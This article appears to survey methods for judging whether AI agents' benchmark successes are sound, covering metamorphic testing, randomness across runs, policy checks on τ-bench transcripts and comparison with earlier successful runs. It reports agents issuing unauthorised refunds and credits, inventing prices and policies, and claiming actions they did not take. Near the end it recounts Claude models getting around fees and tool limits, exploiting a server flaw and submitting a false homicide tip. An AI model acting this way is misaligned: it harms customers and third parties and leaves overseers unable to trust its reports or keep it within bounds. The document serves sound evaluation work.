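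The agent may have compared the prices or just booked the first flight on the list. To find out, the tester shuffles the list and runs the task again. Three flights can appear in six orders, and the cheapest comes first in two of them. An agent that compares prices passes in every order, while one that books the first flight passes in a third of them. The second agent has a (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 4%, chance of passing three random reorderings. A tester who already suspects this shortcut can move the cheapest flight to the end of the list and needs only one run.

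Reordering the list doesn't change a flight's number, airline or departure time, so it can't expose an agent that chose the flight by one of these, for example because it had memorised the flight number from a published solution. The tester next raises the price of the $310 flight to $360 and leaves the list in its original order. The $340 flight is now the cheapest, and an agent that books the same flight as before gets the task wrong.

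Neither change exposes an agent that compares prices but never opens the customer's profile. It books the cheapest flight however the flights are ordered or priced, and every booking is right because the customer is a student. To catch this agent, the tester has to edit the profile so that the customer is no longer a student. The database should then stay unchanged, so the agent fails when it makes the booking.

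| How the agent works | Original task | Flights reordered | Another flight cheapest | Customer not a student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the profile and compares prices | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Checks the profile and takes the first flight | Pass | Pass in a third of orders | Fail | Pass |
| Checks the profile and books a memorised flight | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Compares prices and never checks the profile | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

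An agent that does nothing would also pass the last test, so a correct refusal means little unless the same agent can make the booking for a student.

The tester doesn't have to annotate the follow-up cases from scratch, because the right result for each one follows from the right result for the original. Requiring only that reordering leave the booking unchanged would be a weaker test, since an agent that always books the most expensive flight would pass it.

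### What different changes can expose

The changes a tester can make to an agent's task fall into roughly five kinds.

| Change | What should follow | What a violation can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | The same end state | Dependence on particular phrasing |
| Reorder search results, documents or tools | The same end state | Choices made by position |
| Change a fact that matters, such as a price | A different end state that the tester can work out | Memorised answers and skipped checks |
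| Remove information the task needs | Fewer successes | Leaked or memorised answers |
| Make the task stricter and compare the actions in the two runs | No fewer steps than before | Detours and wasted steps |

Removing information is the odd one out because the agent ought to do worse. If the tester deletes the prices from the search results, and no other tool supplies them, a good agent should say that it can't tell which flight is cheapest. An agent that guesses will book the right one about a third of the time. If it still books the right flight nearly every time, it must be getting the answer from somewhere else. One correct booking proves nothing here, so the tester has to compare success rates over many runs. (Luo and Peng's experiment with planted answers worked the other way round, by adding a leak instead of taking information away.)

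In *AgentAssay*, a framework for checking whether an update has made an agent worse, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes some relations that make sense only for agents. Changing the order in which the agent's tools are listed should not change the result of a task with a clear solution. In a chain of several agents, replacing one with an equivalent agent should not change the outcome. For a job such as cleaning up data, running the agent a second time on its own output should change nothing. Bhardwaj also lists required output formats and word limits, but these are ordinary assertions.

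A relation can be useful even if good agents sometimes violate it. Bhardwaj suggests measuring how often one version of an agent violates a relation and treating a clear rise in the next version as evidence that the agent has become worse. The tester then needs only a relation that is stable over time.

### Rewording the request

Most experiments so far have reworded the request, probably because a language model can produce rewordings easily and nobody has to edit a database. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applied this method to agents that schedule meetings, book travel, handle support tickets and take orders for a shop.

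Gupta compares the end states of two runs, not their text. An "action metamorphic relation" in ReliabilityBench is a pair (φ, ψ), where φ turns one task description into another and ψ specifies how the two end states should be related. In most cases both end states should get the same verdict:

*v*(*S*<sub>f</sub>, *S*<sub>0</sub>) = *v*(*S*′<sub>f</sub>, *S*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *S*<sub>0</sub> is the state before the run, *S*<sub>f</sub> and *S*′<sub>f</sub> are the end states of the source and follow-up cases, and *v* is a verifier that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The equation also holds when both cases fail, so the paper's success rates are more informative than a count of violations would be.

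The experiment used 20 tasks and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Light changes to the request replaced words with synonyms, reformatted dates or reordered the customer's constraints. Medium changes also paraphrased the request, added irrelevant details or had the customer correct themselves partway through. Gupta ran each combination of settings twice. In half of the runs, the tools occasionally returned errors or faulty data to imitate an unreliable network.

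Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original wording to 88.1% (141 of 160) with medium changes. GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Gemini's drop of 14 successes would be unlikely by chance if all the runs were independent, but they come from only 20 tasks, each run eight times at each level of change. Two tasks that failed in every run after rewording would be enough to explain the drop.

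ReliabilityBench still depends on a hand-written verifier for each task, so it misses any error the verifier misses. In one task, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer called Bob. The database contains flight BA-200 at $500 and flight AA-500 at $300. The verifier checks that AA-500 has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. An agent that booked both flights would pass, and would still pass however many times the task was reworded.

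The relations also change only the request, not the flight data, so the cheaper flight stays second on the list in every version of the task. An agent that always books the last flight will always be right. The fall from 96.9% to 88.1% is a good reason not to trust a score based on a single phrasing. It is much weaker evidence of how many of the original successes were lucky, because the most obvious ways to succeed by luck were the same in every version.

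In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 problems from fields such as physics, economics and statistics. Despite the word "agentic" in the title, the models had no tools and only had to write out a solution. Each problem came in eight versions: the original, a paraphrase, one with the facts in another order, a longer one, a shorter one, one set in an exam, one set in a business, and one that added a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception.

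The researchers scored each solution by how closely its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, matched the embedding of a reference solution. They called a response stable if the new wording changed its score by less than 0.05. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had 79.6% stable responses, and the least stable, gpt-oss-20b, had 27.0%.

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust than smaller ones from the same family, but their figures are mixed. The smaller Qwen3 model had a higher share of stable responses than its larger relative, which scored 69.7%. In the other two families with two sizes, the larger model had the higher share, at 67.1% against 50.7% for Hermes and 64.5% against 27.0% for gpt-oss. However, the average size of the change in score was greater for the larger Hermes model (0.109) than for the smaller one (0.086), so the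 smaller one was more robust by that measure.

The scoring method is a bigger problem. Two solutions that differ only in the final number can have almost the same embedding, so a model could change its answer and still count as stable. A model can also lose points without making a mistake, because if it solves the problem correctly and then discusses the added contrast, its text is less like the reference. Adding contrasts lowered every model's average score, by between 0.088 and 0.449. The paper presents this as a weakness that all the models share, though it acknowledges that adding a contrast does not strictly preserve the meaning of the problem. For a test of agents, Gupta's comparison of end states is clearly the better choice, even with an imperfect verifier.

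### Comparing the actions of two successful runs

A tester can also compare two successful runs by an agent. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this comparison in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* to find agents that complete tasks inefficiently. The agents had to find objects in simulated homes. One agent took 367 steps to reach a toilet. When the researchers gave it an extra goal to visit on the way, it needed only 113 steps.

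Any route that passes through an extra stop is also a route to the final goal, so the shortest route can't be longer than the one with the stop. The second run therefore proves that the first was not as short as possible, even though nobody has worked out the shortest route. Their method, NoD-DGMT, has four relations of this kind, and none of the changes should make the run shorter:

- The agent heads for a different object for the first quarter of the run.
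- The tester replaces one action in the middle of the run with an unrelated one.
- The agent has a narrower field of view.
- The room has different materials or lighting.

The researchers applied each relation to 200 pairs of cases with four models and compared step counts only when both runs succeeded. On average, the changed run was shorter in 31.9% of the tests. This happened most often with new materials or lighting (37.0%) and least often with a replaced action (20.3%). In one home, dimmer light made a bed stand out from its surroundings, and the agent reached it in 44 steps instead of 149.

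A violation proves that a shorter route existed, but it is weaker evidence that the agent made a bad decision, because the agent doesn't know where the object is when it sets out. If it searches the kitchen first in the original run, and the extra stop in the second run happens to take it past the right door, the second run will be shorter even if searching the kitchen was sensible. Wu and colleagues give a similar explanation for one of their examples, in which the detour let the agent see more of the home early on.

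Chance could also account for some of the violations. If route lengths varied at random, the second of two identical runs would be shorter nearly half the time, and Wu and colleagues don't report a comparison with simple repeats. They found a shorter route in only 2.2% of cases when they made small random changes to a model's weights, which suggests that chance is not the main cause. But those changes may have made the agents fail more often, and a failed run can't count as a shorter route.

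In the examples above, somebody had to think of each relation and argue that it was valid. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, by Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, derives relations automatically for planning problems such as stacking blocks or delivering goods. It tests deterministic policies, which here are neural networks that always choose the same next action in a given state. The paper counts a state as a bug if the policy's plan from there is worse than the best possible plan, or if the policy finds no plan although one exists.

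Working out the best plan is often too slow. Instead, a program analyses the rules of the problem and calculates a "dominance function" *D*(*s*, *t*), which compares two states *s* and *t*. If *h*\*(*s*) is the cost of the best plan from *s*, then

*D*(*s*, *t*) ≤ *h*\*(*s*) − *h*\*(*t*).

For example, *D*(*s*, *t*) = 3 means that *t* is easier than *s* by at least 3 units of cost. Suppose the policy finds a plan from *s* that costs 10. The best plan from *s* can't cost more than that, so the best plan from *t* costs at most 7. If the policy's plan from *t* costs 9, it has wasted at least 2. In general, *t* is a bug whenever

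*c*(*s*) − *c*(*t*) < *D*(*s*, *t*),

where *c* is the cost of the policy's plan. The state *t* doesn't even have to be the easier one. If *D*(*s*, *t*) = −2, then *t* may be harder than *s*, but by no more than 2, so the best plan from *t* costs at most 12. A plan costing 15 would still reveal a bug.

These relations can't raise false alarms, because the program derives them from the exact rules of the problem, but they can miss many bugs. In Gripper, one of nine kinds of problem, the simplest method compared each state with up to ten altered versions of it and flagged 11.0% of the states as bugs. A combined method, which remembered the results of all earlier runs and searched for better plans directly, flagged 84.1%. In Satellite, the figures were 42.7% and 58.1%. The combined method did at least as well as every other method in all but one kind of problem.

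Nobody can calculate a dominance function for an airline agent, because there is no complete set of rules for how a conversation with a customer can go. But a tester could still keep old results and compare new runs with them. If an agent once completed a harder version of a task in six tool calls and later needs 20 for an easier version, the second run is worth checking.

Neither of these methods looks for lucky successes directly, because wasted steps don't make a success lucky. A relation between actions can reveal lucky successes if it concerns a step that the task requires. Suppose two students with different names ask for the same flight. The agent should check the profile before booking in both runs. If it checks in only one run, the tester has found that the agent doesn't check reliably, even though both students were eligible and both end states are right.

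### Telling a fragile agent from an unlucky run

Real agents, unlike those in the flight example, vary from run to run, so an agent may pass the original task and fail the altered one for reasons unrelated to the change.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two settings for randomness, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' "temperature" to 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness from their choice of words, did not make the scores steadier. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change the occasional word.

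Two runs of an agent on the same input can diverge at a single word and end with different results. In a Django task, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) in two runs with identical input at temperature 0. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. If a tester had reworded the issue before the second run, the rewording would have seemed to cause the different result.

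This kind of variation is common on individual tasks. For example, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so five identical runs would include both a pass and a failure on about 37% of tasks. On such tasks, one source run and one follow-up run would often disagree even if the follow-up task were an exact copy of the source task.

The remedy is to run both cases many times. Suppose an agent passes the original flight task in 18 of 20 runs and the altered task in 11 of 20. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.03, which is the probability of a difference at least this extreme if the alteration had no effect. This is reasonable evidence that the alteration matters.

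A single pair of runs would show very little. If the true success rates are 90% on the original task and 55% on the follow-up, one run of each will give the same verdict 54% of the time. The original will pass and the follow-up will fail about 40% of the time. But an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on both tasks will also produce that pattern in 9% of pairs, so a tester who runs one pair for each of a few dozen tasks can expect several false alarms.

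AgentAssay allows for this by adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If it passes 45 of 50 runs, its observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 96%. The verdict is inconclusive because the true rate could be below 85%. If it passes 180 of 200 runs, the observed rate is the same, but the whole interval lies above 85%, so the agent passes.

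Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Bhardwaj estimates that it takes about 100 runs per task to detect a 10-point drop, but this looks too low for a comparison between two sets of runs. The paper's own formula for that comparison is

*n* = (*z*<sub>1−α</sub> + *z*<sub>1−β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²,

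where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two success rates, α is the risk of a false alarm, β is the risk of missing a real drop, and the *z* values come from the normal distribution. For a fall from 90% to 80%, with α at 5% and β at 10%, this gives about 215 runs of each case. For a fall from 90% to 55%, it gives only 24. Metamorphic tests are therefore much cheaper when the alteration is one that should break a lucky process completely, such as making the customer ineligible.

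Bhardwaj calculates that running each of 50 tasks 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex run costs $5 to $15. One way to save money is to check the results after every run and stop as soon as they are clear, which reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. Another is to use more of the information in each run. AgentAssay can summarise a trajectory as a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, which describe things like how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and whether it recovered from errors. In cases where comparing passes and failures had no chance of detecting a change in an agent, comparing fingerprints had an 86% chance. But a fingerprint can change because the agent has found a better way to work, so somebody still has to check whether the new behaviour is worse.

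Testers who try many relations will also get some false alarms, as with Delta's many starting positions. Bhardwaj corrects for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which for 20 relations and an overall threshold of 0.05 requires the smallest *p*-value to be at most 0.0025. The difference between 18 and 11 successes would not meet that standard, but it would be a reason to test that relation again with more runs.

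A tester who cares about a whole benchmark can spread the runs over many tasks instead. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point difference in average score takes nine runs of the full benchmark per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Roughly the same calculation applies when comparing an original benchmark with an altered copy. Such a comparison can show that an agent depends on an incidental feature of the tasks, but a small drop in the average won't show which successes were lucky.

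### Relations that change the task by mistake

A real difference between an agent's results on the source and follow-up cases can still be the tester's fault. Suppose the search tool's documentation says that the cheapest flight is listed first. Taking the first flight is then a valid method, and a tester who shuffles the list makes the tool's output contradict its documentation. If the agent fails, this shows only that it relied on the documentation.

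Rewording carries similar risks. "The cheapest flight" and "the best-value flight" may be different flights if one includes a bag. Rewriting 5 January as 05/01 turns it into 1 May for an American reader. Reordering a customer's wishes can change which one seems most important. Edits to the data can also go wrong, for instance if the tester raises a price in the search results but the booking tool still charges the old one.

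A tester can catch many of these mistakes in data changes with a short, ordinary program that reads the customer's status and picks the lowest price. If the program's result differs from what the tester expected, the altered task is probably faulty. Rewordings are harder to check this way, but a few people can read both versions and say whether they would act differently.

An altered task can also be valid but harder than the original. Refusing a customer who keeps arguing may take more skill than making a booking. If an agent books the flight for someone who isn't a student, it may have skipped the check, or it may have opened the profile, read it correctly and then given in. Both are failures, but only the first suggests that the original success was lucky. The tester has to read the trajectory to find out which happened.

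### Faults that survive every relation

Some flawed agents pass because the tester chose the wrong variant. For example, an agent might wrongly offer student fares to anyone under 26. If the tester changes the customer to a 40-year-old who isn't a student, the agent correctly refuses and passes, but it would have sold the ticket to a 24-year-old who isn't a student. No list of variants can rule out every such error. The best a tester can do is go through the policy condition by condition, changing one fact at a time and keeping everything else as close to eligible as possible.

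A process that is wrong in the same way every time is even harder to catch. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that consistency tests miss a false claim if a model repeats it however the tester phrases the question. Likewise, an agent that never asks customers to confirm a booking will skip the question in every version of the flight task, and the database will be right each time.

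For some habits, the tester can write a variant in which the missing step changes the outcome. A simulated customer could ask for the cheapest flight but say no when the agent reads out the departure time. An agent that asks before booking will leave the database unchanged, and one that doesn't will make a booking the customer didn't want. But to think of this variant, the tester must already know that the agent is supposed to ask, and it is then usually easier to check the original run for the question.

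## Checking a run against stated rules

A tester who has the trajectory of an airline run can check directly whether the customer agreed to a change. The tester can do the same for any rule that every step of a run must obey, such as "verify the customer's identity before changing a booking".

A rule such as "verify the customer's identity before changing a booking" requires each action to be permissible given everything that has happened so far. Later steps can't undo a violation. If an agent changes a booking at step 6 and verifies the customer's identity at step 9, the run violates the rule even though it contains both actions. The rule doesn't restrict the order of other steps, such as searching for flights.

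A set of such rules is a partial oracle for the whole run. An agent can obey every rule and still book the wrong flight, and an agent that does nothing breaks almost none of them, so testers also have to check the end state.

### What a program can check

A program can check a rule if everything the rule mentions appears in the trajectory in a fixed form, such as a tool's name, its arguments or a field in its result. For example, τ-bench's airline policy requires all flights in a reservation to be in the same cabin, and a program can read the cabin from each tool call.

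Simple programs could catch some of the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found. In the run where Kimi-K2-Thinking sent a refund to a gift card, the booking tool had just rejected the travel certificate that the customer had asked for. The same model did this again in another run, with a refund of $414. A few lines would flag both runs:

```
for each call that changes a booking:
    if the previous such call failed,
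    and this call names a different payment method,
    and the customer has written nothing in between:
        report a violation
```

This check takes almost no compute to run and gives the same result every time. It can still raise a false alarm, because the customer may have said earlier that the gift card would be fine if the certificate didn't work.

Rules about what an agent writes are harder to turn into code. One customer asked Kimi-K2-Thinking to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to New York's LaGuardia airport. The agent opened three of the customer's five reservations, stopped at one from Newark to Orlando, and transferred the case to a human with a note that described that reservation as the Philadelphia trip. The run passed because the task required the database to stay unchanged. A checker would have to interpret the note and compare it with the reservation to catch the mistake.

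For rules like these, testers usually give the policy and the transcript to a language model that acts as judge. The model can read free text, but it is also an oracle and can be wrong.

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao and colleagues' method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, divides an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and communicating. It then compares these actions with the policy, tool results and conversation available to the agent. These comparisons produce four "integrity" checks.

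| Check | What must hold | A violation in a run that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions obey the policy | Mistral-Large-3 offered a $100 certificate to a customer who didn't qualify |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent says about the policy is true | Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation period that doesn't exist |
| Execution consistency | The agent did what it claims to have done | Mistral-Large-3 did not transfer a customer who had agreed to a transfer |
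| Data faithfulness | The data the agent reports match what it retrieved | Mistral-Large-3 quoted a flight number and a price without having searched for flights |

Each check returns 1 if the whole run is clean and 0 if any step fails. Two more checks concern the customer: whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes, and whether it answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't. The stricter score for a run is the product

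*U*′ = *U* × *I*<sub>pc</sub> × *I*<sub>pf</sub> × *I*<sub>ec</sub> × *I*<sub>df</sub> × *I*<sub>intent</sub> × *I*<sub>qf</sub>,

where *U* is τ-bench's own verdict, the next four factors are the integrity checks in the order of the table, and the last two are the checks on wishes and questions. A single zero makes the whole score zero. (The researchers also checked tone, identity and the handling of personal data, but left these out of the formula because every model had a perfect score.)

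In one airline task, a customer wanted to upgrade a basic economy ticket to economy, put it in his own name and add three bags. Mistral-Large-3 told him he had paid $131, estimated the new price at $200 without looking up any economy fares, and quoted a difference of $69. He agreed to pay $69 from his gift card. The new fare was $340, and the tool charged the card $209.

The agent made all the changes listed in the task's annotation, so *U* = 1. The run fails on data faithfulness because the agent made up the new price, on the customer's wishes because he had agreed to $69, and on policy compliance because the agent needed his consent to the real amount. The paper lists no violation of the other three checks, which gives

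*U*′ = 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 × 1 = 0.

The agent deserved its zero, but the paper overstates the case in two places. It says the agent invented the $131, on the grounds that the customer had originally paid $161. But the tool charged $209, which is $340 − $131, and this suggests that $131 was the correct old fare. The other $30 may have been for something like insurance. The paper also says the customer left believing the upgrade had cost $69, although its transcript shows that the agent reported the $209 right afterwards.

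### How many passes survive

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four runs per task and GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer. GPT-5 also judged the runs. It received the policy, the full transcript and the task's annotation, and had to identify the turn where each violation occurred.

| Domain and model | Success rate | Success rate with the six checks | Corrupt share of passes | pass^4 | pass^4 with the six checks |
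|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In retail, the checks reverse the order of the two weaker models. Mistral-Large-3 is 7 points ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking on τ-bench's own score, but 11 points behind when violations count against the score. A shop that chose between them by τ-bench's own score would have picked Mistral-Large-3, which more often misinformed customers or broke the shop's rules.

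The models also differ in how regularly they break rules. GPT-5 had at least one clean pass on 87% of the retail tasks but four clean passes on only 24%, so on most tasks it could follow the rules but sometimes didn't. Mistral-Large-3 passed 84% of the retail tasks at least once but had a clean pass on only 36%, so more than half of the tasks it passed had no clean pass in four tries.

In the airline runs, each model had its own typical fault. GPT-5 most often took or offered actions the policy did not allow, such as unauthorised compensation. Kimi-K2-Thinking made a false or incomplete statement about the policy in 22 of its 36 corrupt successes. Mistral-Large-3 got data wrong in 27 of its 63, often by miscalculating a total or inventing flight details.

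### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5 graded its own runs as well as the other models'. If it misinterprets a rule, it may break that rule as an agent and then fail to flag the violation as a judge. It had the lowest rate of corrupt successes in both domains, but the experiment can't show how much of that lead comes from failing to flag its own violations.

The researchers validated the judge in three ways. First, a program looked for tool calls that were not in the task's annotation. It confirmed 60 of the 67 unnecessary calls and 155 of the 171 forbidden actions that the judge had reported. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the judge had seen the same annotation. Second, people read a random sample of 150 judgements about other types of error and agreed with 134. Third, they read all 131 airline runs that the judge had classified as corrupt successes. They confirmed 30 of 32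 for GPT-5 (93.8%), 34 of 36 for Kimi-K2-Thinking (94.4%) and 60 of 63 for Mistral-Large-3 (95.2%).

These figures measure false alarms, and the paper doesn't estimate how many violations the judge missed. The judge had cleared about 165 other airline passes from the three models, and reading those would have taken only slightly more work than reading the 131. It would also have shown whether GPT-5 missed more violations in its own runs than in the other models' runs.

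Testers could also measure how often the judge misses violations by planting faults, as in mutation testing. They could take runs that careful readers agree are clean, delete the request for confirmation from some, change a price in the agent's message in others, and count how many of the altered runs the judge catches. Using several models as judges could show whether GPT-5 is unusually lenient when it judges runs by GPT-5 agents.

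Human readers make mistakes too. Cao and colleagues describe two runs of a task in which the customer asks to add insurance to an existing booking. They credit GPT-5 with correctly refusing because nobody can add insurance after booking. But when Mistral-Large-3 told the same customer that insurance is available only at the time of booking, they listed this as an invented rule. The Mistral run contained far worse violations, so its overall classification still holds, but the counts for each type of error are less reliable than the overall totals.

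False alarms can't explain the change of ranking in retail. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged a share *f* of each model's flagged retail passes. The clean success rate would be 0.16 + 0.52*f* for Mistral-Large-3 and 0.27 + 0.34*f* for Kimi-K2-Thinking, and the two rates would be equal only at *f* = 0.61. The checks on the judge suggest that *f* is nearer 0.1 or lower. Correcting for missed violations could restore the original ranking only if the judge had missed many more of Kimi-K2-Thinking's than of Mistral-Large-3's.

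### Small violations and missing rules

A bigger doubt about the ranking is whether all the violations matter. In one run, Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified and did not mention that a cabin upgrade is possible. This invalidated the run's pass, just as the unapproved $209 charge did. The equation for *f* also works if *f* stands for violations too small to matter. The paper doesn't count violations by severity, so nobody knows whether that *f* is nearer 10% or 60%.

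Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. An airline could instead multiply together only the checks for a few serious matters, such as unapproved charges and false confirmations, and report the other checks as separate percentages. That would also limit false alarms, which add up as a benchmark multiplies more checks together. If each of six checks wrongly failed 2% of clean runs, independently of the others, about 11% of clean runs would fail.

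Some of the lucky successes discussed earlier break no rule. An agent that books the first flight on the list can have the customer's consent, report the right price and do what it claims to have done, so all six checks return 1. An agent that fails to verify the customer's eligibility is easier to catch, because the judge can report the omission if the policy requires verification.

The method also cannot detect violations of unwritten norms that experienced staff follow, or faulty reasoning that happens to lead to correct behaviour. The researchers propose recording the agent's reasoning as well. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

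### Customers who hang up too early

Cao and colleagues also found faults in τ-bench itself by reading the transcripts. In the "Phantom Booking", the simulated customer ended the conversation before GPT-5 could book the flight. The same thing happened in GPT-5's run with a grieving widower, who had just confirmed a $771 booking.

By ending the conversation early, this fault saved GPT-5 from a false reject but gave Mistral-Large-3 a false accept. Given the same customer as in the Phantom Booking, Mistral-Large-3 correctly explained that her ticket did not qualify for a refund. It then offered to cancel the ticket anyway and give her a $100 certificate that the policy does not provide for. She said yes and ended the conversation. The run passed because the database was unchanged, but with one more turn the agent would presumably have cancelled the ticket and failed.

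The paper treats these endings inconsistently. It excuses GPT-5 because the simulator left it no turn, but it treats two of Mistral-Large-3's unexecuted promises as signs of a systematic failure to carry out actions, even though the customer's last message ended the conversation in those runs too. An appendix attributes 4 of Mistral-Large-3's 14 execution errors to the simulator. The benchmark's designers could remove the problem by letting the agent finish its work after the customer's last message.

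Two parts of the grading also contradict each other. For the Phantom Booking task, the benchmark includes written assertions that the agent should not cancel the existing reservation or change its flight. A separate new booking satisfies both assertions, but any run with a new booking fails the grader's other check, which compares the whole database with the expected one. The task's author evidently expected the agent to refuse everything and did not consider that it might then offer the customer something the policy allows.

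The task with the $209 upgrade listed no facts that the agent had to communicate, so the grader did not check the prices that Mistral-Large-3 quoted. The refund task that an idle agent passes also listed no such facts.

### Acts on other people's websites

Agents with internet access can affect systems that no grader inspects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of such behaviour by Claude models:

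- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. If a benchmark asked for a figure from such a database, an agent that avoided the fee would return the same figure as one that paid, and a grader that checked only the answers would pass both.

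Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts. The review began in July 2026 with cybersecurity tests in which the models were not supposed to have internet access, and later widened to tests in which they were. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. As Rijo points out, Anthropic does not give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate how common the behaviour is. The cases show that such acts happen during evaluations, but they can't be compared with the 27% to 78% on τ-bench.

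The case that attracted the most attention also shows how a list of rules can fail to cover what a run does. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, it filled in the police's tip form and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

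A program that checked the run against the listed prohibitions might well have found no violation. Judges could reasonably have disagreed about whether a false tip is destructive. The case for a data faithfulness violation is much clearer, because the agent referred to a description it had never retrieved. However, Procedure-Aware Evaluation applies that check to messages to the user, so a tester would have to extend it to everything an agent writes, including text it types into forms.

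Better instructions would give a checker more explicit rules to compare a run against. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after incidents in cybersecurity tests, advises evaluators to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It also recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In those incidents, Claude had been told that it had no internet access when it did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led it to doubt that the systems it reached were real. The wording also affects checking, because an agent that goes online after reading a false claim about its access has not disobeyed an instruction.

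Anthropic then recommends giving the same statement of scope to a monitor, either a program or a language model, that alerts a human and ends the run when the agent goes outside the scope. A list of permitted actions will catch some behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. If the list for the web-page task had not included submitting forms, a monitor could have stopped the agent before the tip reached the police. It would also have blocked harmless searches, because a search box is a form too, unless the list allowed them.

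## Comparing a run with other successful runs

A tester can check an airline agent against the airline's policy, but there are no written rules for how a coding agent should fix a bug reported in a GitHub issue, even though some ways are better than others. The tester can instead use earlier runs that passed as a derived oracle, by working out what several of them have in common and measuring how far a new run departs from it.

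The method assumes that most runs with a correct end state also had a sound process. If so, a lucky run should look unusual beside them.

### Steps that every successful run shares

The simplest version requires only the steps that every successful run included. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) presents such a tool for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The tool takes 2 to 10 passing runs, recorded as screenshots, and merges them into a graph. It treats two screenshots as the same state if they look nearly identical or, in doubtful cases, if a language model judges that the differences don't matter. It then keeps the states that lie on every path from the start to a successful end.

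Suppose an agent has to open VS Code, a code editor, and search for some text. Only some successful runs show a loading screen, so it is optional. All of them show the main window, the search dialog and the results, so these states are essential. A new run passes if it contains all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right one, even if other states appear in between.

Sharma and colleagues built a model from three passing runs and tested it on 25 others. It classified all 25 correctly, but the test was easy because in 11 of the 14 failing runs, the computer lacked the VS Code extension that the task needed, so some screens probably couldn't appear. The tool also checks the final screen, and the experiment doesn't show which failures that check would have caught alone.

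Three runs are a small sample to learn from. If a loading screen appears in 70% of good runs, it will appear in all three examples about 34% of the time, and the tool will then reject good runs that lack it. With ten examples, the risk falls to about 3%. More examples won't help if they all share the same flaw. For example, if none of them includes a certain check, the tool will never require it.

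*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1967 result by Gold, which implies that observed runs alone cannot in general identify the exact rules behind them. A pattern missing from those runs may be wrong or just rare.

### How AgentLens scores a coding run

AgentLens, the tool behind the term "Lucky Pass", adapts this merging method to coding agents. It doesn't require particular steps. It scores how closely a run resembles successful ones and how steadily the run moves towards a fix:

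1. It labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label can depend on what came before. Reading a file is exploration at first, but verification if the agent has already edited that file.
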